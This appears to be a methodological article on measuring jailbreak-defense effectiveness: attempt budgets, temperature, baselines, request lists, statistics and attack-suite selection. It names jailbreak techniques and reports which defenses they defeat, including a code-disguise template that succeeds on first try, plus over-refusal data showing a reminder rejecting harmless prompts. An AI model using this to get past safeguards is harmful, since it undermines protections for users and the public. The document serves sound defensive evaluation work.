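A defense can still help when an attacker repeats requests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues sent 100 plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B 100 times each. The undefended model gave a harmful answer at least once to 52 of the requests, and the model with SAGE did so for only 7. Most of this 87% relative reduction would apply to a persistent attacker who only repeats the same requests.

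Testers can get results for every budget from a single set of stored responses. If $k$ of the $M$ responses to a request were harmful, the chance that a random selection of $N$ of them includes at least one harmful response is

$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}.$$

The average over all requests is the ASR at $N$ attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing the curve of ASR against $N$, which would let readers look up the ASR for the number of attempts that matters to them.

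### Combining several attacks

A similar choice arises when the suite contains several attacks. Mia and colleagues found that the average success rate across nine attacks fell from 34.00% to 6.44% with the reminder. The nine rates with the reminder were 20%, 18%, 8%, 6%, 6% and four zeros. An attacker who knows which attack works best would use that one, so the relevant fall for them is the strongest attack's, from 76% to 20%.

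An attacker could also try all nine attacks on each request. The published rates only set limits on the share of requests that would then be broken. With the reminder, that share would be at least 20%, because one attack alone breaks that many, and at most 58%, the total if no two attacks broke the same request. Without the reminder, the share would be between 76% and 100%. The reminder's absolute reduction could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 80 percentage points, and calculating it would require the results for individual requests.

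The terminology makes these cases hard to tell apart. Chouldechova and colleagues note that "Top-1" ASR means the share of requests broken by at least one attack in some papers, and the success rate of the single best attack in others. They also found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and that the published code often omits the calculation.

### Sampling settings

How temperature and related settings affect the ASR depends on how the tester counts successes. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment with two Llama 2 models, taking 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many vulnerable requests became slightly less likely to succeed, while others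 went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which can be enough to produce a harmful response in 49 tries.

Monteuuis and colleagues likewise found that the target model's temperature changed the ASR by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and concluded that papers needn't report the temperature. That advice may be reasonable for ranking attacks on undefended models, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues' results for SAGE show that it is bad advice for tests of defenses. The table gives the number of requests, out of 100, for which the disguised attack succeeded at least once in 100 attempts.

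| Model | Temperature 1: undefended | Temperature 1: SAGE | Temperature 0: undefended | Temperature 0: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 59 | 83 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 | 17 | 86 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 | 12 | 74 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 | 25 | 81 | 14 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, SAGE produces a relative reduction in attack success of 39% at a temperature of 1 and 81% at 0. Both comparisons are fair, because each used the same settings with and without SAGE, but they estimate its effect at different temperatures. Many chatbots run at a temperature well above zero, and a test at zero would make SAGE look about twice as effective as it is for their users.

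Zhang, Liu and colleagues think SAGE is so sensitive because the model assesses the request and answers it in a single response. Every new attempt therefore gives the attacker another chance at a favorable assessment. A reminder may have the same weakness, since it also leaves the decision to the model's response, but they did not test reminders.

Low temperatures can also make the attempt budget meaningless. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang, Liu and colleagues sent the same prompt 100 times at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, which essentially repeated one attempt 100 times. They now recommend counting the distinct responses to each request and treating a low count as a warning. A low count isn't conclusive, because a defense that blocks every attempt with the same stock refusal will also produce one.

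### What the defended arm is compared with

The undefended arm needs some kind of prompt, even an empty one, and the choice of prompt determines what the fall in attack success rate can show.

The simplest baseline is an empty system prompt. *Beyond the Prompt* used this kind of comparison for the self-reminder, keeping the model and decoding settings the same and changing only the input. If the ASR falls, the tester can say that adding the text caused the fall, but not which property of the text was responsible. It might be the meaning, the length, or the mere presence of a system prompt.

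The length of a system prompt could plausibly explain the fall in success for some attacks. *Mission Impossible* (2024) notes that a system prompt can make a model safer, but that a longer one also makes some attacks harder to run because they need more computation. *Is the System Message Really Important to Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) found that one set of jailbreak prompts succeeded against Llama 2 7B 100% of the time without a system message and 7% of the time with a long one. Those prompts appear to have been generated for models without a system message, which would explain the 100% success rate. The long message differed from an empty one in both length and content, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

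A deployer usually has a system prompt already, often one supplied by the model's developer, and wants to know whether adding a reminder would help. The right comparison arm for her is the prompt she would otherwise use. A reminder's effect may be very different there than with an empty prompt, because some default prompts already contain a reminder. For example, the original system prompt for Llama 2 contained an instruction that answers should not include harmful, unethical or illegal content, so a test that adds a reminder to it measures the effect of a second reminder.

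Vendors also change their defaults. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) notes that Llama 2's original prompt is no longer recommended because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The paper tested Llama 2 with both the old prompt and an empty one, Vicuna with its default prompt, and Mistral and Llama 3.1 with an empty one. "No defense" therefore meant different things for different models. This isn't a problem as long as readers look at one model at a time.

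#### A neutral prompt of equal length

A tester needs a third arm to attribute the fall to the reminder's wording. This arm uses a neutral prompt that doesn't mention safety but has the same length and position as the reminder. Suppose the ASR is 60% with an empty prompt, 45% with the neutral one and 20% with the reminder. The full effect is 40 percentage points, of which 15 come from adding text of any kind and 25 from the reminder's content.

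Published tests of jailbreak defenses rarely, if ever, include this arm. A deployer deciding whether to add the text to an empty prompt doesn't need to know why it works. The reason does matter if she already has a long system prompt, because she may then gain only the 25 points. It also matters when researchers conclude that a model "responds to" an appeal to responsibility, or try to improve the wording.

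A few recent studies come close to this control. *Mind the GAP* (2026), which studies agents that call tools, gives every arm the same ordinary deployment prompt, then adds a safety instruction in one arm, encouragement to use tools in another, and nothing in a third. The two additions are similar in length, so the design can show whether their content matters. However, the encouragement pushes the agent toward the behavior that the safety instruction restrains, so it is not neutral.

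Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, compared eight families of system prompts on 13 models, keeping the user's requests the same. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse when the prompt stressed refusing unsafe requests than when it stressed answering directly. Both conditions included a system prompt, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence so far that the content of a safety prompt has its own effect, although most of it was a general shift toward refusing. The study measured refusals of plain requests, not jailbreak success, and using a prompt that favors answering as the baseline will make the gap larger than using a neutral one.

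In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) included minimal, near-neutral prompts and measured changes inside the models instead of in their answers. They counted how many of a model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, changed noticeably when they added a system prompt. Across 14 models, prompts that gave the model a persona changed 50.3% of the layers on average. Safety prompts changed 7.3%, statistically indistinguishable from the 4.9% for minimal prompts. Prompt length did not explain the larger effect of persona prompts, since they were slightly shorter than the safety prompts.

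Usama and Chang see this as one reason safety prompts are easy to jailbreak. But they used 100 everyday questions, and a good safety prompt should change little when the question is harmless. A small internal change could also turn a borderline answer into a refusal. Their experiment would be more informative about jailbreak defenses if they repeated it with harmful requests and also measured the ASR.

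### When a single attempt is the right measure

Researchers who report the ASR for single attempts can reply that most people who misuse a chatbot don't search systematically for a prompt that works. They might copy a jailbreak from a website, try it once or twice and give up. He et al. argue that unlimited retries are unrealistic because commercial services limit how many messages a user can send, and may warn or suspend accounts that keep sending harmful requests. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) similarly considers it impractical for an average attacker to try every known jailbreak on every request.

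A few retries hardly weaken this argument. The reminder that cuts the success rate of each attempt from 20% to 5% cuts the success rate over three attempts from 49% to 14%, which is still a relative reduction of 71%.

The argument works best when the harm grows with the number of harmful answers. If 10,000 people each ask a chatbot once for an insulting message to send to a colleague, the reminder reduces the number who get one from about 2,000 to 500. The deployer needs this 75% reduction at a single attempt, provided that the test uses the kinds of requests and jailbreaks her users try.

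A fall in the attack success rate doesn't reliably estimate the fall in harm when one success is enough to do the damage. Suppose 10,000 people all want the same dangerous instructions, and the first to get them will post them online. The deployer then faces 10,000 attempts at one request, and at a success rate of 5%, somebody will almost certainly succeed. Limits on individual accounts don't help much, because the attempts come from different people, and there are no such limits for open models that people run on their own computers.

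Rate limits also offer little protection against an attack that works on the first try. In tests by He and colleagues, a single fixed template that disguises the request as code succeeded on the first call for 62% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B. A casual user who copies such a template doesn't need to be persistent. A single-attempt ASR can capture this risk only if the attack suite includes the template.

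## The choice of harmful requests

A reminder's measured benefit also depends on which harmful requests the tester uses, even when the model, the attacks and the number of tries stay the same. This is easy to check in the self-reminder study because Xie and colleagues used the same jailbreak prompts with all ten of their malicious instructions and published the attack success rate (ASR) for each instruction.

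### One reminder on ten instructions

On ChatGPT, the reminder cut the ASR by 69 percentage points for one instruction and by only 26 for another. Five of the instructions ask for misinformation and five for toxic content. The average ASR fell from 80.3% to 24.5% for misinformation, a drop of 55.8 points, and from 54.1% to 14.2% for toxic content, a drop of 39.9 points. The reminder therefore worked better on misinformation when measured in percentage points, but better on toxic content when measured by relative reduction (73.8%, compared with 69.5% for misinformation).

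The same calculation for all four models gives these averages:

| Model | Absolute reduction, misinformation (points) | Absolute reduction, toxic (points) | Relative reduction, misinformation | Relative reduction, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 55.8 | 39.9 | 69.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 | 28.7 | 2.1 | 75.6% | 100% |
| Vicuna | 15.0 | 19.2 | 17.0% | 22.4% |
| Llama-2 | 13.9 | 4.5 | 63.3% | 70.6% |

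The relative reduction was larger for toxic content on every model, while the absolute reduction was larger for misinformation on every model except Vicuna. This is mainly because an ASR can't fall by more points than its starting value. One toxic instruction succeeded only 35% of the time on undefended ChatGPT, so even a perfect defense would have lowered its ASR by only 35 points.

GPT-4 is the most extreme case. It already refused almost all of the toxic instructions, so the misinformation instructions accounted for 93% of its reported 15-point fall in jailbreak success. Xie and colleagues would have reported a fall of 2 points if they had tested only the toxic instructions, and 29 points if they had tested only the misinformation ones.

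Across the ten instructions on ChatGPT, the relative reduction stayed between 64% and 82%, while the absolute reduction varied much more, from 26 to 69 points. A deployer whose users send a different mix of requests would therefore do better to apply the relative reduction to her own undefended ASR than to expect the published 48-point reduction. This only works if her model responds to the reminder as ChatGPT did, and Vicuna responded differently.

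ChatGPT may have had a particular weakness for misinformation, or the five misinformation instructions may have been milder than the five toxic ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's developers may have prioritized overtly harmful requests in training, and that words like "blackmail" make such requests easier to spot. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers have no principled way to make requests equally difficult across risk areas. They compare the problem to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Comparing the two kinds of request would be more informative if both samples came from what users actually ask.

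### How much the list adds to the uncertainty

The ten reductions on ChatGPT have a mean of 47.9 points and a standard deviation of 13.4. If the ten instructions were a random sample from a larger population of harmful requests, the 95% interval for the average reduction in that population would be

$$47.9 \pm 2.26\times\frac{13.4}{\sqrt{10}},$$

or roughly 38 to 57 points. The factor 2.26 comes from the t distribution, which allows for having only ten values. For GPT-4, the same method gives an interval of about 5 to 26 points around the average of 15.

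An interval based on the variation between the five repeated runs would be much narrower, extending only about 1.5 points either side of the mean for ChatGPT. But every run used the same ten instructions, so if those instructions happen to suit the reminder unusually well, all five runs share the error. The study's tiny p-values also come from these runs and have the same limitation.

Statisticians call this problem clustering. The 2,900 responses in each arm of the ChatGPT test belong to ten clusters, one for each instruction, and responses within a cluster tend to be alike. The standard error of the reduction would be about 1.1 points if the responses were independent, but it is 4.2 when calculated from the ten instructions. The 2,900 responses in each arm therefore give about as precise an estimate of the average reduction as 200 independent ones would.

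Clustering also arises when a tester reuses one list of requests on several models. Nguyen and colleagues tried 50 requests on three models and pooled the results into 150 cases. If one model readily answers a request, the other two are probably more likely to answer it too, so 150 such cases provide less information than 150 different requests would. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the differences they found are statistically significant.

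Xie and colleagues chose their instructions to cover different purposes and did not draw them at random, so the interval of 38 to 57 points is only a rough guide. It also leaves out any uncertainty about the choice of jailbreak prompts. The reminder's benefit on ChatGPT still isn't in doubt, because the ASR fell for all ten instructions. If the ASR for each instruction were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of ten falls would be 1 in 1,024. But the wide interval is a reason to distrust the exact size of the benefit, especially when comparing it with another defense's.

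### What 50 requests can detect

Many tests of prompt-based defenses use about 50 requests. With so few, testers can estimate a defense's effect more precisely by comparing each request's results with and without the defense, which removes the differences in difficulty between requests. In the ChatGPT data, ignoring this pairing would widen the interval from about 10 points either side of the mean to about 14.

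When each of $n$ requests gets one try per arm, the comparison depends on two counts. Let $b$ be the number of requests that succeed only without the defense, and $c$ the number that succeed only with it. Requests with the same outcome in both arms cancel out. The absolute reduction is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the defense did nothing, each request that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split between $b$ and $c$ at least as uneven as the observed one would then be. If five requests become safe with the reminder and none become unsafe, the chance of a split this uneven is 2 in 32, or 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. If six become safe and none become unsafe, the chance is 3.1%. So a list of 50 requests with one try each can't establish a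 fall of less than 12 points, even if the reminder never makes anything worse.

Larger effects can be ambiguous too. In the tests by Mia and colleagues, the reminder reduced the success rate of the PAIR attack from 22% to 6%, or from 11 of the 50 requests to 3. If the remaining three were among the original 11, then $b=8$ and $c=0$, and the p-value is 0.8%. If they were three different requests, then $b=11$ and $c=3$, and the p-value is 5.7%. The success rates are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the outcome for each request to know how strong the evidence is.

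Even if none of 50 harmful requests succeed against the defended model, the true jailbreak success rate could be as high as about 7%.

Fifty requests are enough to detect the largest effects. In the same tests, the reminder cut AutoDAN's successes from 38 requests to 10, a fall too large to attribute to chance, however much those two groups overlap. Small effects, such as the gap between two good defenses, are harder to detect. If a reminder made 10% of requests safe but a different 5% unsafe, the success rate would fall by 5 points, and a tester would need about 460 requests for an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

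### Near-duplicates

AdvBench has 520 requests, but many of them are nearly the same. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found 24 that concern bombs. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted only 58 distinct behaviors in the whole list.

The repetition probably comes from how the list was made. According to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench, the benchmark's creators wrote 50 harmful requests by hand. They then repeatedly showed five of them to a language model without safety training and asked for ten more. A model shown similar examples again and again will tend to produce similar requests.

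The cost of near-duplicates depends on how alike their outcomes are. If a list of $n$ requests consists of groups of $m$ similar ones, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group, the list is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent requests. With 520 requests in 58 groups, $m$ is about 9. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the 520 requests to about 104, and a correlation of 1 reduces them to 58. For a defense test, the relevant outcome is the change in each request's result between the two arms.

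Near-duplicates can also shift the average, because a topic with 24 versions counts 24 times. If Xie and colleagues are right that words showing obvious bad intent help a model refuse, a list with many requests about bombs will contain many of the requests on which a reminder works best.

Nguyen and colleagues, like Zeng and colleagues, used 50 AdvBench requests selected to avoid duplicates. Mia and colleagues used the first 50 entries in AdvBench, which may cover fewer than 50 distinct behaviors. The p-values above treat those 50 entries as independent, so the p-values are, if anything, too favorable to the reminder.

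### Requests that aren't harmful

The test can also fail because some of the requests are harmless. A test has content validity if its items represent what it is supposed to measure, so a list of harmful requests should contain requests that a model ought to refuse.

Chu and colleagues combined the usage policies of five companies into one policy with 16 categories of forbidden use, and collected ten questions for each category, 160 in all. Some questions came from earlier lists and others from a language model, and two people checked that each one violated the policy in its category. Without any jailbreak, the ASR across eight models ranged from 31% on Llama 2 to 52% on Vicuna.

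The average ASR for plain questions varied widely by category, which suggests that these high rates don't mean all eight models were very unsafe. It was 6% for hate and harassment and 8% for terrorist content, but 86% for political activities, 88% for impersonation and 94% for a category about disclosing the use of AI.

Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that answering many of the questions on the list wouldn't violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading. The adult content category, for example, includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

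They then compared the ten political questions with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, which prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. They judged that complying would be a clear violation for only one question, borderline for seven, and clearly not a violation for two. Many of the questions are about whether the model *can* do something and don't include enough detail for it to do it. Given a request for persuasive scripts for calling voters, Llama 3 produced a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name and district. The only clear violation was a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, which Llama 3 refused.

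Chu and colleagues reported that political questions had an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading because the questions don't measure violations of the ban. A question about whether a model is able to break a rule is a poor test of whether it will. That remains true even if, as a defender of the list could argue, companies may forbid things that aren't dangerous and the list's creators checked the questions against their combined policy, not just OpenAI's.

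The jailbreak results are another reason to doubt the list. In six of the 16 categories, the average ASR across the jailbreak methods was lower than for the plain questions. For political activities, it was 67% with a jailbreak and 86% without. The models already tended to answer the plain questions, so there were few refusals to overcome, and an encoding or a rambling role-play was more likely to prevent an answer than to elicit one.

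#### How mild requests distort a defense test

A reminder that only makes a model more cautious can look effective on a list like this. Suppose that a tester has 100 requests, of which 60 are clearly harmful and 40 are mild. She wraps them all in the same jailbreak and tries two reminders:

| Defense | Clearly harmful requests answered (of 60) | Mild requests answered (of 40) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
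| None | 30 | 36 | 66% |
| Reminder A | 30 | 12 | 42% |
| Reminder B | 3 | 36 | 39% |

The mild requests in the list make a bad defense look almost as effective as a good one. Reminder A lowers the measured success rate by 24 points and Reminder B by 27. But Reminder A prevented no seriously harmful answers and made the chatbot refuse 24 people with reasonable questions. Reminder B prevented 90% of the seriously harmful answers without making the chatbot refuse any reasonable questions, yet its relative reduction is only 41% because the mild requests are counted too.

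Real reminders can behave somewhat like Reminder A. Mia and colleagues report that the 2023 self-reminder made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse 22% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, up from 8%. If someone had mislabeled those prompts as harmful, the reminder would have appeared to reduce ASR by 14 points.

A second opinion on the labels would help, although the two annotators who checked the 160 questions didn't prevent the problem. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 request lists, notes that AdvBench's creators assigned the harm labels themselves and reported no measure of agreement between raters. A tester can catch many mild requests by sending the whole list to the undefended model without a jailbreak and reading the requests it answers. Some of those answers will be real safety failures, so she should judge each request against a written policy before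 removing it.

Mazeika and colleagues also wanted many of the requests in HarmBench to be for help that a person couldn't easily get from a search engine, so they included 100 requests that come with a specific document or other context, which makes the answer almost impossible to look up. A reminder that prevents these answers does more good than one that prevents the model from giving information found in an encyclopedia.

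### Requests that the model already refuses

Blatantly harmful requests cause the opposite problem, called a floor effect. Well-trained models refuse nearly all of them when no jailbreak is used, which leaves a defense almost nothing to improve. In 2023, aligned models already refused almost every plain AdvBench request. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, plain requests succeeded 24% of the time on Vicuna but never on Llama 2 or Qwen3-8B, so even a perfect reminder would have shown no benefit on those two models.

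Mia and colleagues argue that testers should judge a defense by its "marginal security gain beyond native alignment", and that gain can be small in their own results. On the harmful XSTest prompts without a jailbreak, the reminder lowered the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2.51% to 2.01%, a difference of one prompt out of about 200. The 72% relative reduction on Qwen3.5-4B comes from a net change of about five prompts, for which McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 6%.

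The reminder's benefit on the same Llama model averaged 27.6 points under the nine jailbreak attacks, and a test with only plain requests would have missed nearly all of it. A developer could reasonably conclude from such a test that a typical user gains little from the reminder, but not that it is useless against someone trying to get around the model's training.

A floor can also depend on how many times each request is sent. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers when Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 plain requests once. When they sent each request 100 times, the same language-model judge labeled at least one response harmful for half of the requests. A reminder could have reduced the number of harmful answers only in the second test, although the requests were identical.

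Some testers might try to avoid the floor by keeping only the requests that succeed against the undefended model. If they select requests after a single try, the undefended ASR on the shortened list is 100% by construction, and it would fall on a second try even without a defense. They need to run the undefended arm again on the remaining requests and use the new result as the baseline.

### Tuning a reminder on the test requests

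The choice of requests also matters before the test if the developer uses them to improve the defense. Suppose that she writes 20 reminders, each with a 20% chance of a harmful answer to any request. She tries each on the same 50 requests and publishes the best result. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will have an ASR of about 10%. It will appear twice as good as the others, but its ASR on new requests would return to 20%.

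Xie and colleagues avoided this by optimizing their reminder on jailbreak prompts and instructions that were not in the final test. HarmBench sets aside 100 of its 510 behaviors for development and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning attacks or defenses on the test behaviors or on any that are "semantically identical" to them.

The ban on identical meanings matters because of near-duplicates. A developer who splits AdvBench at random will almost certainly put some bomb requests in each half. A reminder that mentions weapons would then do well in the test, even though she never looked at the test half. She can prevent this by grouping similar requests before the split and keeping each group on one side.

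### One reminder on three benchmarks

Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the self-reminder on three public benchmarks in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* and got a different result on each. They used a single attack on three diffusion language models, which write by filling in gaps instead of going from left to right. On HarmBench, the reminder lowered the ASR by 4 to 7 points, to between 69.5% and 72.0%. On JailbreakBench, the ASR rose for all three models, and on StrongREJECT it did not fall.

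Gan and colleagues could have reported that the reminder helps slightly if they had used only HarmBench, or that it backfires if they had used only JailbreakBench. They conclude that it doesn't reliably stop their attack, which is a safer conclusion than either.

The harmful requests may not explain the whole difference, because each benchmark also used its own scoring method. A classifier made for HarmBench judged the HarmBench responses, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the JailbreakBench responses. StrongREJECT averages a score for each response, so its result isn't a share of successful attacks. To find out how much the requests contribute, a tester would have to score the responses to all three lists with the same judge and definition of success.

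## The choice of attacks

Gan and colleagues kept the attack fixed and changed the requests, but the reminder's measured benefit also changes when a tester keeps the requests and changes the attacks. The tester has to decide which types of jailbreak to include, how to pick the individual prompts, and whether the attacker may adjust to the defense. A good choice on one of these doesn't make up for a bad choice on another. For example, a suite with a dozen types of jailbreak still doesn't test an attacker who adjusts to the defense if all its prompts were written before the defense existed.

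### One reminder against nine attacks

When Mia and colleagues tested the self-reminder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average jailbreak success rate across nine attacks fell from 34.00% to 6.44%, but the size of the fall differed greatly between attacks. Each attack was tested with 50 requests, so a different outcome on one request changes that attack's success rate by 2 percentage points.

| Attack | Type | No defense | Reminder | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
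|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Readable prompts evolved by trial and selection | 76% | 20% | 56 | 74% |
| CodeChameleon | Request disguised as a programming task | 62% | 18% | 44 | 71% |
| DeepInception | Nested fictional scenes | 42% | 8% | 34 | 81% |
| TAP | Tree search over revised prompts | 40% | 6% | 34 | 85% |
| Cipher | Encoded request | 40% | 0% | 40 | 100% |
| PAIR | Repeated revision by a language model | 22% | 6% | 16 | 73% |
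| Jailbroken | Hand-designed tricks | 22% | 0% | 22 | 100% |
| ICA | Invented examples of compliance | 2% | 0% | 2 | 100% |
| GCG | Computer-optimized string | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |

Of the last two attacks, GCG never worked on the undefended model and ICA worked on one request, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reminder to prevent. The average still gives each of them the same weight as AutoDAN, which worked on 38 requests.

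The average therefore depends on the weight of each attack. Let $w_j$ be the weight of attack $j$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let $u_j$ and $d_j$ be its ASR without and with the defense. Then

$$\text{absolute reduction}=\sum_j w_j(u_j-d_j),\qquad \text{relative reduction}=1-\frac{\sum_j w_j d_j}{\sum_j w_j u_j}.$$

An attack that never works, with or without the defense, pulls the absolute reduction toward zero. It doesn't change the relative reduction, because it adds nothing to either sum in that formula. The next table applies the formulas to four suites drawn from the same nine attacks, with equal weights within each suite.

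| Suite | No defense | Reminder | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine attacks | 34.0% | 6.4% | 27.6 | 81% |
| Without GCG and ICA | 43.4% | 8.3% | 35.1 | 81% |
| AutoDAN and CodeChameleon | 69.0% | 19.0% | 50.0 | 72% |
| PAIR, ICA and GCG | 8.0% | 2.0% | 6.0 | 75% |

The same reminder on the same model lowers the ASR by 50 points in one suite and 6 in another, while the relative reduction stays between 72% and 81%. Relative reductions are not always this stable. Refusal examples, another defense in the comparison, cut the ASR of the Cipher attack from 40% to 0% but that of AutoDAN only from 76% to 66%. Their relative reduction is therefore 100% in a suite of Cipher prompts, 13% in a suite of AutoDAN prompts and 41% across all nine attacks.

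Reweighting the attacks can also change which defense looks better. The prompt that ranks safety above helpfulness left an average ASR of 6.22%, close to the reminder's 6.44%. It averaged 7% on AutoDAN and CodeChameleon, where the reminder averaged 19%, but the reminder did better on PAIR, TAP, DeepInception and Jailbroken, averaging 5% compared with 10.5%. The other three attacks never succeeded against either defense. A tester's choice of which two attacks to leave out could therefore have made either defense look clearly better.

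Equal weights don't reflect how often attackers use each method. PAIR and TAP both have a language model revise the prompt, so this approach counts twice in the average of nine attacks. A deployer could weight each attack by how often it appears in her own logs. If she has no logs, she will learn more from the result for each attack than from any average.

#### Types that a suite leaves out

None of the nine attacks is a conversation that escalates over several turns. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) tested safety system prompts on Qwen3.5-4B against four fixed jailbreaks and two escalating conversation attacks. The system prompts did about as well as the other defenses against the fixed jailbreaks, but poorly against the escalating conversations. The paper's own defense, a small trained add-on to the model, blocked about 30 percentage points more of those conversations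 than the undefended model did. Testing only single messages would have hidden most of that difference.

Lowet and Kurzeja also put long stretches of harmless book text between the system prompt and one of the jailbreaks. The system prompt helped less as the text got longer, and with enough text the model did worse with the system prompt than without it. They suspect that the model attends less to distant instructions. The 2023 self-reminder might be less affected because it repeats its instruction after the user's message, but they did not test it.

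#### An early result on rewritten requests

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) had already found that the self-reminder's benefit depends on the type of attack. It tested the defense on a late 2023 version of GPT-3.5, using 390 questions in 13 categories. The three attacks were handwritten jailbreaks from public sources (24 for each question), PAIR, and a new attack in which the target model rephrases the request in milder words. Each attack had up to about 25 attempts per question, and a question counted as jailbroken if any attempt worked.

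| Attack | No defense | Reminder | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 51.3% | 35.9% | 15.4 | 30.0% |
| PAIR | 72.8% | 67.2% | 5.6 | 7.7% |
| Milder rewriting | 81.0% | 75.4% | 5.6 | 6.9% |

Takemoto's explanation is that the reminder helps the model recognize the elaborate setup in a handwritten jailbreak. The rewritten requests contain hardly any setup. On GPT-3.5, the successful prompts from the new attack averaged only 2.5 words longer than the original questions, and PAIR's averaged about 20 words longer.

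That is probably not the whole explanation, because the reminder cut the success rates of PAIR and TAP by 73% and 85% in the 2026 comparison. The two studies used different models and very different requests. Takemoto's list includes questions about legal opinions and political lobbying, and GPT-3.5 answered most of those without any jailbreak. A reminder to be responsible is unlikely to make a model refuse them. These mild questions can help explain why all three reductions were smaller than those in the 2026 comparison, but not the gap between the handwritten and rewritten attacks, because every attack used the same 390 questions.

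### Dropping the weak prompts

After choosing the types of attack, testers usually prefer prompts that work. Xie and colleagues dropped 16 of their 74 usable prompts because these succeeded no more than 20% of the time on undefended ChatGPT. The 47.87-point fall in jailbreak success they report is for the other 58.

The published figures set a limit on what the reduction would have been without the filter. The reminder could have lowered the ASR of each dropped prompt by 20 points at most, so the average reduction for all 74 prompts could be no more than

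$$\frac{58\times 47.87+16\times 20}{74}\approx 41.8\ \text{points}.$$

If the reminder made no difference to the dropped prompts, the average reduction across all 74 prompts would be 37.5 points. The filter therefore added at least 6 points to the reported benefit, and perhaps 10. It hardly affects the relative reduction, which was reported as 71% and would be between 66% and 73% with all 74 prompts, as long as the reminder didn't make any of the dropped prompts more successful.

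One argument for filtering the attacks in a test suite is that those that never work against the undefended model are no threat. If a tester added a thousand such prompts, the absolute reduction in jailbreak success would shrink almost to zero, but the deployer would be just as safe. This is a good reason to remove prompts that fail every time, and it is why filters are still common. Lowet and Kurzeja, for instance, chose four fixed jailbreaks that worked on at least 10% of queries to the undefended model.

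The reply is weaker for prompts that sometimes work. The 20% filter would have excluded a jailbreak that succeeds on 15% of attempts, but a user who tries it five times has a 56% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. The filtered result is still useful, but it only measures how much the reminder helps against jailbreaks that already work well. A paper that reports it should state the threshold and how many prompts fell below it, as Xie and colleagues did.

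A tester who keeps only the prompts that beat the undefended model also can't see whether a defense makes an attack more successful. In the 2026 comparison, a defense called Erase-and-Check, which removes parts of the input and checks what is left, raised PAIR's ASR from 22% to 28% and TAP's from 40% to 44%. These increases amount to only three requests for PAIR and two for TAP, so they could be due to chance, but this kind of filtering would have hidden even a large increase.

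#### Prompts chosen on a different model

Xie and colleagues filtered their prompts on ChatGPT but also used them on three other models. On GPT-4, the prompts succeeded only 20% of the time without the reminder. A suite filtered on GPT-4 would have started from a higher success rate, leaving more room for the reminder to reduce it.

Jailbreaks written for one model can work less well on another than asking the question plainly. In Takemoto's tests on GPT-4, the handwritten jailbreaks succeeded on 35.4% of the questions, while repeating the plain question succeeded on 46.9%. Takemoto attributes this to many of the jailbreaks having been written for GPT-3.5. Testing a defense with such jailbreaks would mostly measure how outdated they are. A tester should therefore select jailbreaks again for each model.

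### Replaying attacks that worked once

Selection causes a more serious error when the tester keeps only the attempts that succeeded and treats those successes as the undefended result. Suppose she tries 1,000 combinations of a jailbreak and a request, each with a 30% chance of success per try. About 300 succeed, and she keeps those. She then adds a defense that does nothing and runs the 300 again. About 90 succeed, because each still has a 30% chance. If she reports the undefended ASR on her collection as 100%, the useless defense appears to have lowered it to 30%.

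As with requests selected after a single try, she has to run the undefended arm again.

| Defense | ASR when she selected the attacks | New run, no defense | New run, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that does nothing | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| One that lowers each chance to 10% | 100% | 30% | 10% |

The second defense is useful, but comparing it with the run used to select the attacks exaggerates its effect. Success falls from 100% in that run to 10% with the defense, a reduction of 90 points, or 90%. In the new run without the defense, only 30% of the attacks succeed, so the true reduction is 20 points, or 67%. Both new runs, with and without the defense, must give every attack the same number of tries.

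The size of the error depends on how much the attacks differ from each other. If $p$ is an attack's chance of success per try, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across the candidates, then the attacks that succeeded once will succeed on the next try at an average rate of

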